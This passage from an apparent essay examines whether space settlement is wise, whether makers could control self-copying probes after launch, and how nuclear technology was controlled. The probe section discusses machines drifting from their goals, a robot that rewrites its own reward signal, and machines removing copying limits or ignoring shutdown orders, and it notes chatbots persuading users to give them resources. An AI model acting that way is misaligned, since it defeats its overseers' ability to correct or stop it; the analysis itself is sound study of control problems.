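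Deudney's six dangers build on one another. Settlements far apart would fight, as people on frontiers often have, and a system built to push asteroids away from Earth could also aim them at it. Under threat from space, governments would drop treaties on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, and people on Earth might accept a totalitarian world government for protection. Settlers would meanwhile evolve or redesign themselves into different species with little sympathy for one another. More groups inventing more things would also create dangers that nobody can foresee. Deudney therefore wants no one to settle space for at least several centuries.

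Al Globus, who favours settlement, answers each point in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. He mainly objects that Deudney never compares these dangers with those of staying on one planet. A large asteroid, a nuclear war or a supervolcano could kill everyone on Earth, but independent settlements would survive and could repopulate it. Globus also thinks asteroids make poor weapons, since a nuclear warhead is much easier to hide and aim. Engineers could save the Earth by changing an asteroid's arrival time by only a few minutes, but an attacker would have to predict its path very accurately, often years ahead, while astronomers were tracking it.

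These replies weaken the asteroid argument considerably. But a settlement is a refuge only if it can survive without Earth. If Earth's industry failed, a settlement that still imported its chips would last only until its spares ran out. While settlements depend on Earth in this way, they could bring some of Deudney's dangers without providing Globus's insurance.

Globus is less convincing about machines. He says that new species take a long time to evolve, but a machine differs from humans as soon as it is built. He suggests that the vacuum between settlements might hold back even a superintelligence, although vacuum is much less of an obstacle to machines than to people. Deudney also warns that weapons able to wipe out a species become easier to use when the attacker belongs to a different one. A review of his book, also called *Dark Skies* (2023), replies that this is nothing new, citing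 smallpox in the Americas, and that how fast people develop defences matters more. The smallpox example supports Deudney, because a difference in immunity was enough for catastrophe even though Europeans and Native Americans were the same species, and a machine would be immune to any germ it released.

Deudney and Bostrom disagree less about timing than about whether settlement reduces or increases existential risk. A pause of a few centuries would lose so few galaxies that Bostrom's total utilitarian should accept it if it made humanity's survival even slightly more likely. Evidence could help with the disagreement about risk. Small settlements that still depend on Earth would show whether they can become self-sufficient and whether their politics turn hostile, and people on Earth could cut off supplies if the results were bad.

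### What else would have to be settled

Even if researchers proved that machines could be conscious and happy, people would still disagree about whether present humans have a claim not to be replaced. Nearly every moral view gives living people a claim not to be killed, so the hard case is a peaceful replacement, in which people have fewer children and machines gradually take their place. Kulveit says most people want their children to inherit the future. One reader of *Alignment and Succession* felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to AIs. Another imagined people getting to know a kind, intelligent AI and choosing it as their heir.

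Surveys of how common these attitudes are would help if the claim rests on what people want, but not if human life has a special worth whatever people think. Consent would also be hard to interpret if machines were persuasive, and Kulveit notes that some chatbots already persuade users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. Machines could settle space without replacing anybody if humans kept the Earth. But humans would then depend on the machines' restraint, since a Dyson swarm built without regard for them could block their sunlight.

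People also disagree about whether more value is always better. One test is a choice between a certain flourishing civilisation around one star and a 1 per cent chance of one around every star in Bostrom's supercluster, with nothing otherwise. If value simply adds up, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much as the certainty. Anyone who refuses it thinks either that extra lives matter less as their number grows or that such gambles are wrong for some other reason. On the first view, the Solar System might provide most of the value worth having, and the case for filling other galaxies would be weak. No observation can decide between these views, though such examples can show people what each view would require them to accept.

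Maximising value without limit also requires knowing exactly what to maximise. *Alignment and Succession* shows that popular definitions of value fail, because random noise has the highest complexity by one standard measure and a dispersed cloud of gas has the highest entropy. The essay accuses Faggella of avoiding the problem by inventing a word, "potentia", for what he values. It compares successionists to someone who would replace a forest with plastic plants and drones because they offer more greenery and birdsong. A reader replied that a better forest is quite possible, with enormous living trees, more species and no mosquitoes, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth. The comparison therefore supports keeping the original while trying something new, but doesn't show that humans are the best possible beings.

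People also disagree about who may decide. *Alignment and Succession* says that humans may defend their place without proving that they deserve it. A reader replied that AI companies, or the AIs themselves, could claim the same right and take over. The essay needs a principle that limits what each party may do to others. Even a ban on force might not be enough if people could lose power gradually through lawful trade.

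Sutton would leave such questions to decentralised cooperation, and he distrusts central control based on fear. But nobody can call back a probe travelling at close to the speed of light. If every group may follow its own plans, the first group able to launch self-copying probes decides for everyone else. Sutton's objection to imposing one future on the world applies to that launch as well as to a ban. The case for a collective decision is stronger if there is evidence that governments can restrain a powerful technology for decades without becoming tyrannical, and weaker if they have repeatedly failed.

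## Could anyone control the machines after launch?

The first group to launch self-copying probes may soon lose control of them. To keep control, the group would have to get new orders to the probes in time, and the probes would have to keep following orders through thousands of rounds of copying.

### Orders that arrive late

A radio order gains only slowly on a fast probe, and a longer head start delays it in proportion. If the makers send the order *h* years after launch to a probe flying at speed *v*, it arrives after a further

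t = hv/(c − v)

years, where *c* is the speed of light. A ten-year head start gives these results (arithmetic):

| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Years for the order to arrive | Years until a reply gets home |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 |
| 99% | 990 | 1,980 |

The long delays apply to probes that keep flying, but probes that stop at each star to copy themselves are much easier to catch. A probe that flies ten light-years at a tenth of light speed and then spends 500 years copying itself, as Freitas's design would, averages only 1.7 per cent of light speed.

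Control then depends on how much the machines can do while they wait for an answer. If a probe takes 500 years to copy itself, makers less than 250 light-years away could review its report and get a reply back before it finished. They would have far less time with factories that double in number every year. At a star ten light-years away, the reply would arrive 20 years after the report left, and by then one faulty factory could have become a million.

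In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, describes a ship leaving that year for the planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light-years away, at a quarter of light speed. It would arrive in 2098, and its first message from there would reach Earth in 2118, when nearly everyone who had worked on the launch would be dead. With messages taking about 20 years each way, the makers could set general policy, but the machines would have to handle any emergency themselves.

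The machines would also need a way to recognise a genuine order. The makers could sign their messages with a secret code, but they would have to keep it safe for centuries. If they lost the code, they could no longer command the machines, and a rival who stole it could take over the fleet.

### Copying errors and changing goals

If the number of probes doubles each generation, one probe becomes 100 billion, enough for every star in the Galaxy, in about 37 generations. If each copying has a 1 per cent chance of altering the machine's goals, a line of 37 copyings has a 69 per cent chance of keeping them intact. If the chance is one in a trillion, there is only about a one in ten chance that even one of the 100 billion copyings introduces an error.

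The real number of generations would probably be much higher than 37, since doubling cannot continue for long. A line of machines that crosses 65,000 light-years in ten-light-year hops is copied 6,500 times. At a 1 per cent error rate, practically no such line would keep its original goals, and even at one in 10,000, only about half would.

Engineers could reach the rate of one in a trillion for stored data. Before switching on a copy, the probe could calculate a short check number from the copied instructions and compare it with the number for the original. Random damage would get past a 40-bit check number about once in a trillion times, and a longer number would catch more. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) points out that such machines would be carefully designed, whereas evolution has no foresight. One reader of Centauri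 Dreams thought designers could eliminate mutation entirely. Another replied that the designers would need to be completely certain, because nobody could reverse a mistake once the machines were among the stars.

A check number protects the instructions, but a machine with perfect instructions can still change its behaviour. If the machines learn, identical copies will have different experiences at different stars and may come to act differently. David Eubanks gives a fictional example of behaviour changing without a copying error in a 2012 essay that a reader posted in the same discussion. A mining robot that can redesign itself receives an internal reward for producing ore. It eventually finds out how to write the reward signal directly and no longer needs to mine.

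The machines would also have to interpret their instructions. A probe ordered to leave inhabited planets alone might find microbes under a moon's ice and have to decide whether the order applies. Two probes could interpret the same order differently, and each would pass its interpretation on to its copies.

The original goal may also be wrong. Suppose the designers tell the probes to build as many telescopes as possible and forget to set a limit. Exact copying would carry that mistake to every star the probes reach. The designers could let the probes accept corrections, but then a thief or a faulty probe could also change the goal. Fixing the goal permanently would prevent this, but then no one could correct a mistake in it.

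Less intelligent machines would be easier to control, since a machine that follows a fixed routine has little scope to reinterpret it. But they would probably be worse at building a factory on an asteroid that nobody had studied. The harder it is to reach complete closure from unfamiliar rock, the more independence the makers would have to allow the machines.

### The fastest spreaders take the frontier

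A rare change can matter a great deal if the changed machines spread faster than the others. Suppose the original line of probes stays at each star for 500 years, while an altered line leaves after 100. Both travel ten light-years between stops at a tenth of the speed of light. After 6,000 years, the original line has travelled 100 light-years and the altered line 300. The altered line has reached 27 times the volume, so it holds at least 96 per cent of the settled stars.

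The economist Robin Hanson developed this argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists land at a star, gather resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. The number of seeds from one star that survive to settle new ones is roughly

G = R/(CA),

where *R* is the resources that the colony gathers before launch, *C* the cost of a seed and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. If *G* is above one at the frontier, a colony there has something to spare. It can leave earlier or aim farther, and its descendants then pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until *G* falls to one and nobody can go any faster without dying out. Colonists at the frontier therefore spend everything on speed, and on average only one of all the seeds from each star succeeds.

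This result requires colonists whose values differ or can change, colonies that are free to act on those values, and enough time for the fastest to pull ahead. The original makers' wishes have no effect on it. Hanson also assumes that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because it would be so hard to enforce claims against seeds that travel at a large fraction of light speed. In a mailing-list message that March, he estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

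The argument is weaker if the machines hardly vary. If only one copy in a trillion were altered, there might be no faster line to select. Hanson wrote in April 1998 that it was unclear how much such machines would mutate. *Space races* adds that Hanson's model assumes short hops and therefore many generations, whereas probes sent over long distances go through only a few. Selection would have little effect on Armstrong and Sandberg's probes until they arrived, because they fly straight to each galaxy.

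Makers could also order every probe to spread as fast as possible and put off its other aims. An altered line of probes could then gain little by hurrying, so the original aims might survive. But the makers would have to give up most of what helps them keep control, because a probe loses time when it stops to report home or detours around an inhabited system. Selection is therefore a more direct threat to cautious behaviour than to the machines' final aims.

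Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If catching runaways takes as many resources as he thinks, that era has to come before launch or very soon afterwards.

### War between distant branches

If the machines do diverge, Torres expects them to fight. Torres published the argument in the journal *Futures* and summarised it in the Nautilus article. Like Deudney's, it starts from settlers who become different species. These species cannot read one another's intentions, so when one arms itself for safety, the others see a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

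On Earth, a state can keep the peace between people who distrust each other. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power a Leviathan. Torres argues that no Leviathan could govern the stars, because its police would arrive decades or centuries late. Threats of retaliation would not work well either. A victim with many neighbours might not know which one had attacked, and a neighbour might strike first because it feared an attack. Torres therefore wants to delay space settlement: "the longer the delay, the better", as quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

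*Thomas Hobbes in Space* replies that isolated colonies would have little to fight about, because they share no resources and rarely communicate. Colonists might reasonably not care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) that an invader would have to cross an enormous distance to attack defenders already in place, who could destroy whatever it came to take. The invader would do better to settle one of the billions of undefended stars.

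This is a good argument against wars of plunder but a weaker one against attacks motivated by fear. An attacker that only wants to destroy a planet needs neither brakes nor supplies for a return journey. A one-ton object at 99 per cent of light speed carries the energy of about 130,000 megatons of TNT. If it came from ten light-years away, the light from its launch would arrive only 37 days before the object, compared with 90 years for a craft at a tenth of light speed (arithmetic). Machines scattered across thousands of asteroids would be much harder to wipe out, and the survivors could strike back. Deterrence might therefore work better between scattered machines than between planets.

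Ćirković also argues that aggression comes from natural selection, which machines would leave behind. He undermines this a few pages later by comparing a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with one whose goal is to make spaceships. He says the spaceship-maker would win and fill the universe with its values, so pointless goals would die out. That is natural selection among machines, and it favours the ones that spread, whether or not they are peaceful.

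Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, asks how the danger compares with that of staying on Earth, where people will probably also alter their bodies and build new kinds of mind, and where hostile groups live much closer together. He accepts that there may still be a real problem, and gives the example of settlers in a science fiction series who bombard Earth with asteroids.

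Distance makes war harder, so Torres's argument that war would be constant is doubtful. But distance also makes policing harder, so the argument that no common authority could govern the machines is strong. Even if the branches left one another alone, their makers would have no say in what they did.

### Limits on copying

The makers could try to build control into the machines. A biologist commenting on Centauri Dreams suggested imitating the limit on cell division. Many human cells can divide only about 40 times, partly because the ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division. A probe could carry a similar counter that drops by one each generation and stops replication at zero.

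The counter would limit distance as well as numbers. Forty generations of ten-light-year hops would reach at most 400 light-years, a region of roughly a million stars (arithmetic). But any machine whose counter breaks would keep copying after the others have stopped. Cancer cells escape the natural limit on cell division in a similar way, by rebuilding the ends of their chromosomes. Several independent counters would make an accidental escape much less likely, but a machine able to redesign itself might remove them all at once.

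A probe that depends on a stock of chips from Earth, as Borgue and Hein's does, will run out of them even if it is damaged or stops following commands. To escape that limit, it would have to develop its own chip industry, a much bigger task than changing a number in its memory.

The machines could also check one another. If three machines inspected every new copy and each missed a dangerous fault one time in a thousand, all three would miss it one time in a billion, provided their mistakes were independent. But machines of the same design would tend to miss the same faults, so all three would fail together more often than that. A probe that arrived alone would have no other machines to inspect its first copy. And if most of the machines at a star had already changed, they would reject copies that had not.

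Under a stricter rule, no probe could copy itself until it received permission from home, so copying would stop if the makers died out or lost contact. A request and its reply would take 20 years for a probe ten light-years from home and 130,000 years for one 65,000 light-years away. Stopping for permission every ten light-years would add about 420 million years to Hart's 650,000-year crossing of the Galaxy, and stopping every 100 light-years would add about 42 million (our calculation). Patient makers could accept this, since even the longer delay is a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.

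Competition is a more serious problem for this rule. A line of probes that lost the rule, or a rival's fleet that never had it, could cross the Galaxy hundreds of times faster. *The Great Filter*, another essay by Hanson, argues more generally that colonists who linger or choose not to copy themselves become outnumbered. Limits on copying therefore work best when every group that can launch probes adopts them and copying errors are so rare that no unrestricted line appears.

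### Hunter probes

Other machines might hunt down any that escaped their limits. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned against building self-copying probes at all. According to Kipping, they also suggested that some civilisations might have built machines to prey on such probes.

Researchers have mostly studied probes that come to hunt other probes by accident. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how copying errors could cause this. A small error produces a slightly different probe, but a larger error might produce probes that no longer recognise their ancestors as their own kind and consume them for material.

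Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated such predators on a network of 500 stars, using equations that biologists apply to animals. For a single star, and with simpler symbols than his, they are

dR/dt = aR(1 − R/K) − kRP

dP/dt = gRP − mP.

*R* is the number of ordinary probes, *P* is the number of predators and *K* is the largest number of ordinary probes the star can support. The other letters set how quickly each kind multiplies and disappears. In the second equation, the number of predators stays constant when *R* = *m*/*g*. If there are fewer ordinary probes than that, the predators disappear faster than they replace themselves, so the ordinary probes recover.

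In one of Forgan's examples, each star can support 20,000 ordinary probes, but with predators the population balances at 1,000 per star, 95 per cent lower. The populations often rise and fall before they settle, and in some runs they keep oscillating. Forgan concluded that predators would not reduce the population enough to explain why we see no probes. The 2022 paper criticises some of his assumptions but also finds that predators cannot explain why we see none.

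Forgan's result applies less to hunters built on purpose. His predators need prey to reproduce, whereas designed hunters could copy themselves from asteroids and stay on guard after the prey had gone. His rates are also illustrative, since nobody has data on such machines. Designed hunters might completely clear a single star of probes, if they could find every one hiding there.

Hunters sent after runaway probes would still have to catch the frontier. Wiley argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that hunters with the same top speed never can, because the runaway probes keep moving outwards in every direction. Hunters that stopped less often to copy themselves could overtake some of them, but only in one direction. Suppose the runaway probes average 5 per cent of light speed and have a 1,000-year lead. By simple arithmetic,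 hunters that average 10 per cent would catch the edge after another 1,000 years, 100 light-years from home. There would then be about 17,000 stars to clear, and one missed probe could start the spread again.

Hunters would do better if they were already waiting at each star, but the makers would have to send out an earlier wave of armed, self-copying machines that could travel everywhere. Those machines could also drift, and they would be more dangerous than the probes they were meant to police.

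### What control is left

Once probes have launched, their makers can no longer prevent them, but can still decide not to send more. The makers can also contain the launched probes for as long as the limits on copying hold. A limit that depends on a part the machines cannot make is more reliable than one that depends on the machines following instructions.

Operators could realistically recall probes only if they were few, slow and near home. Once there are many copies, even a very reliable shutdown order isn't enough. If each of a million machines had a 99.99 per cent chance of obeying the order, about a hundred would carry on, and any one of them could rebuild the population.

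Makers could steer their machines longest through built-in instructions and radio messages, but this control is weak because they cannot force a machine to comply and may not learn for centuries whether it has. Makers who wanted firmer control would have to send slow probes that reproduced for only a few generations and depended on parts from home. Such a fleet could explore the nearer stars, but it could not fill the Galaxy, and it would spread more slowly than any fleet built without those limits.

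## How well was nuclear energy controlled?

A nuclear bomb ought to be much easier to control than a self-copying probe, because it cannot make more bombs, stays where its owners put it, and needs material that is very hard to produce. Since 1939, people have tried to control nuclear energy through secrecy, international ownership, inspections and treaties. They have been most successful at limiting how many countries have the bomb, and least successful at preventing it from being built at all.

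### The physicists' secret

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, which physicists call fission. If each fission releases enough new neutrons, they split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which can power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented his ideas to keep them secret, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

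News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep further work on it quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Fermi thought it was cautious to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume the worst and prepare for it.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Joliot's team heard nothing for weeks, so it published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. The report appeared in March, the same week German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends pressed harder for secrecy. Under their scheme, authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.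 Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and even Fermi said he would accept the majority's wish.

Joliot refused to join the pact in April. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose its funding for work on reactors. The French also thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, if it was possible at all. They soon published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, and official research followed.

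The scheme needed every capable laboratory to cooperate, so one refusal was enough to end it. A narrower secret about graphite lasted longer. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

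Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but even with a graphite reactor, Germany would still have needed to run it for months, extract plutonium from its fuel and design a bomb, all during a war. British scientists and the French refugees who joined them also kept working with heavy water because the result was secret.

By the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. This secrecy slowed other countries while the United States built the bomb, so it was containment rather than prevention. Szilard himself had helped start the American programme by approaching the government with Albert Einstein.

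The American monopoly lasted only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on information from inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The US government had also published an official account in August 1945, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, and that it proved especially helpful. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had supported publication, although he was usually obsessed with secrecy. In any case, every government already knew from the attack on Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

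### A plan to own the world's uranium

In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed to put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under international control. Its technical advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not stop countries from cheating if they ran their own uranium plants. They wanted a United Nations body to own all uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. Countries would keep their own power stations and run them on "denatured" fuel, which the UN body would have made unsuitable for bombs. The body would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would start an arms race far ahead of the others if the arrangement collapsed.

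Bernard Baruch, a financier, made the American proposal tougher before presenting it to the UN in June. He told delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He proposed leaving mining and refining to private firms, removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and punishing violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

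Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. When the UN's atomic commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

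The Soviet Union had practical reasons to refuse. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, said its only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know about its research or its uranium. Baruch wanted it to reveal both before he decided whether to make a deal. Inspectors might also have found targets for an attack on the Soviet programme. Joseph Stalin had committed himself to a bomb anyway, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

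Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each likely to produce it. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted to use it in diplomacy. By mid-1946, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

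One case can't firmly establish that conclusion, and there is less evidence about Soviet decisions than American ones. But the difficulty over inspections did not depend on Stalin's personality or Baruch's vanity. The original plan also had a technical flaw that agreement would not have fixed. It relied on denaturing nuclear fuel to make it unusable in bombs, but a country with an enrichment plant can enrich diluted uranium again, and plutonium from power reactors is still usable in a bomb. The plan attempted all four kinds of control, including the recall of existing bombs, and achieved none of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first bombs, nonetheless credits the plan with influencing later nuclear safeguards.

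### Why fissile material is a choke point

Every known nuclear arsenal relies on uranium-235, plutonium or both. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is chemically almost identical to the rest but slightly lighter. Enrichment plants therefore have to separate it by mass, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

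The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one bomb. Extracting 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would require about 3.5 tons of natural uranium, even if none of the uranium-235 were lost in the process (arithmetic).

Uranium ore is hard to control. The United States secretly tried to monopolise high-grade deposits. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need radically new extraction methods to use its own low-grade ore, but the Soviet test proved him wrong. Enrichment and plutonium plants are much easier to control because they are expensive and need specialised equipment that suppliers can refuse to sell. Inspectors can also measure the material that goes in and out.

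Uranium enrichment is an imperfect choke point because power stations need enriched uranium too. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent uranium-235, typical for reactor fuel, takes about 60 per cent of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent, which is suitable for bombs. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work (by calculation). A country with a large civilian enrichment plant is therefore already close to being able to make bomb material.

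### Nine nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on this choke point. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear energy peacefully, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Comparing the two figures overstates the treaty's success, because Kennedy was arguing for action and describing what might happen without it. Still, only seven of the about 30 countries that run nuclear power stations have nuclear weapons.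 Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons and stopped. American pressure and protection were a large part of why South Korea and Taiwan did so, so inspections alone don't explain the restraint.

A few countries have given up their nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them to Russia by 1996. These countries could do this because they knew where their weapons were. Ukraine's experience may discourage other countries from giving up theirs. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

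The treaty's failures mostly involve plants and equipment with civilian uses. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan got around the controls on suppliers. He worked for a Dutch firm in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home and helped Pakistan enrich uranium. His network later used workshops and middlemen in several countries to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and the network soon collapsed. By then it had been selling for well over a decade, so governments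 had contained the technology badly. The need to produce enriched uranium was a stronger barrier than the secrecy around the designs. Buyers still had to assemble the centrifuges and run them until they had enough uranium, and Libya gave up before it had a bomb.

### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

Containment did not limit the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe put the combined American and Soviet arsenals at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. World stocks peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

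The decline began with the end of the Cold War. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the statement with helping to prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. The knowledge of how to build a bomb remained, but between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of the scarcest ingredient, highly enriched uranium, from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

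By January 2026 the total had fallen to 12,187 warheads, more than 80 per cent below the peak. That figure includes retired weapons that still await dismantling. The stockpiles available for use grew over the previous year, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute:

| Country | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
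| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

These are estimates, so changes as small as those for India and North Korea are uncertain. But SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising too, because countries are dismantling old weapons more slowly and deploying new ones faster, according to Space War's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

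Russia and the United States no longer have a treaty that limits their nuclear arsenals. New START, which they signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though both sides said they were keeping to the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, argues in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that those limits had restrained any Russian build-up.

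The treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries agreed that month on the need for new talks, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), but the United States wanted to include China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller. In November the leaders of all three countries repeated the words of 1985 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Control by treaty worked for decades, but it depended on governments continuing to renew it.

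### Accidents that nearly happened

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several came close to exploding by accident or mistake. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several steps towards detonation as it fell, and a safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented the explosion.

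During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

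The Goldsboro case is the best supported, because engineers could examine the bomb. The submarine story comes from witnesses' conflicting accounts, given decades later. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm if he had reported it as real. Even so, the safety of a great many people depended at times on one switch or one person's judgement.

Engineers and governments learned from such events. The United States added coded locks to its weapons and stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after one crashed in Greenland in 1968. But 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles were still on high alert in January, according to SIPRI figures in Mail.ru's *В SIPRI спрогнозировали рост ядерных арсеналов в мире* (2026). Leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real.

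### Power stations

The worst accident in civil nuclear power happened at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. Operators were testing a reactor at low power with several safety systems switched off. The reactor was unstable in that state because its output rose as its cooling water turned to steam. When the operators tried to shut it down, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction, and the reactor exploded.

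Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the rods at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it. Secrecy can help contain a dangerous technology, but here it kept a safety warning from the people who needed it. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. A study for the UN estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and other estimates are higher. Nobody could retrieve the fallout, and about 40 per cent of its caesium-137, one of the most persistent contaminants, has still not decayed after 40 years (calculated from its half-life).

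Critics of nuclear regulation argue that control then went too far. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, even with Chernobyl included. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has nonetheless fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal. Strict rules caused deaths if they made reactors so expensive that utilities built coal plants instead.

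The complaint has merit, but regulation was only one reason construction slowed. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the 1970s, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. South Korea controlled its costs by building the same few designs repeatedly. The complaint also applies better to safety rules than to limits on enrichment. A country denied an enrichment plant can import its fuel, so it loses little electricity, though it has to depend on foreign suppliers.

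### A spaceship that arms control helped to stop

Controls on nuclear weapons also closed off a way into space. In 1958 the company now called General Atomics began Project Orion, a design for a spaceship that would throw small nuclear bombs behind it. Each explosion would push against a heavy plate at the rear, and shock absorbers would smooth out the blows. Freeman Dyson worked on the project, and his colleagues flew a small model with ordinary explosives. They hoped to send people to Mars and Saturn within about a decade, long before chemical rockets could.

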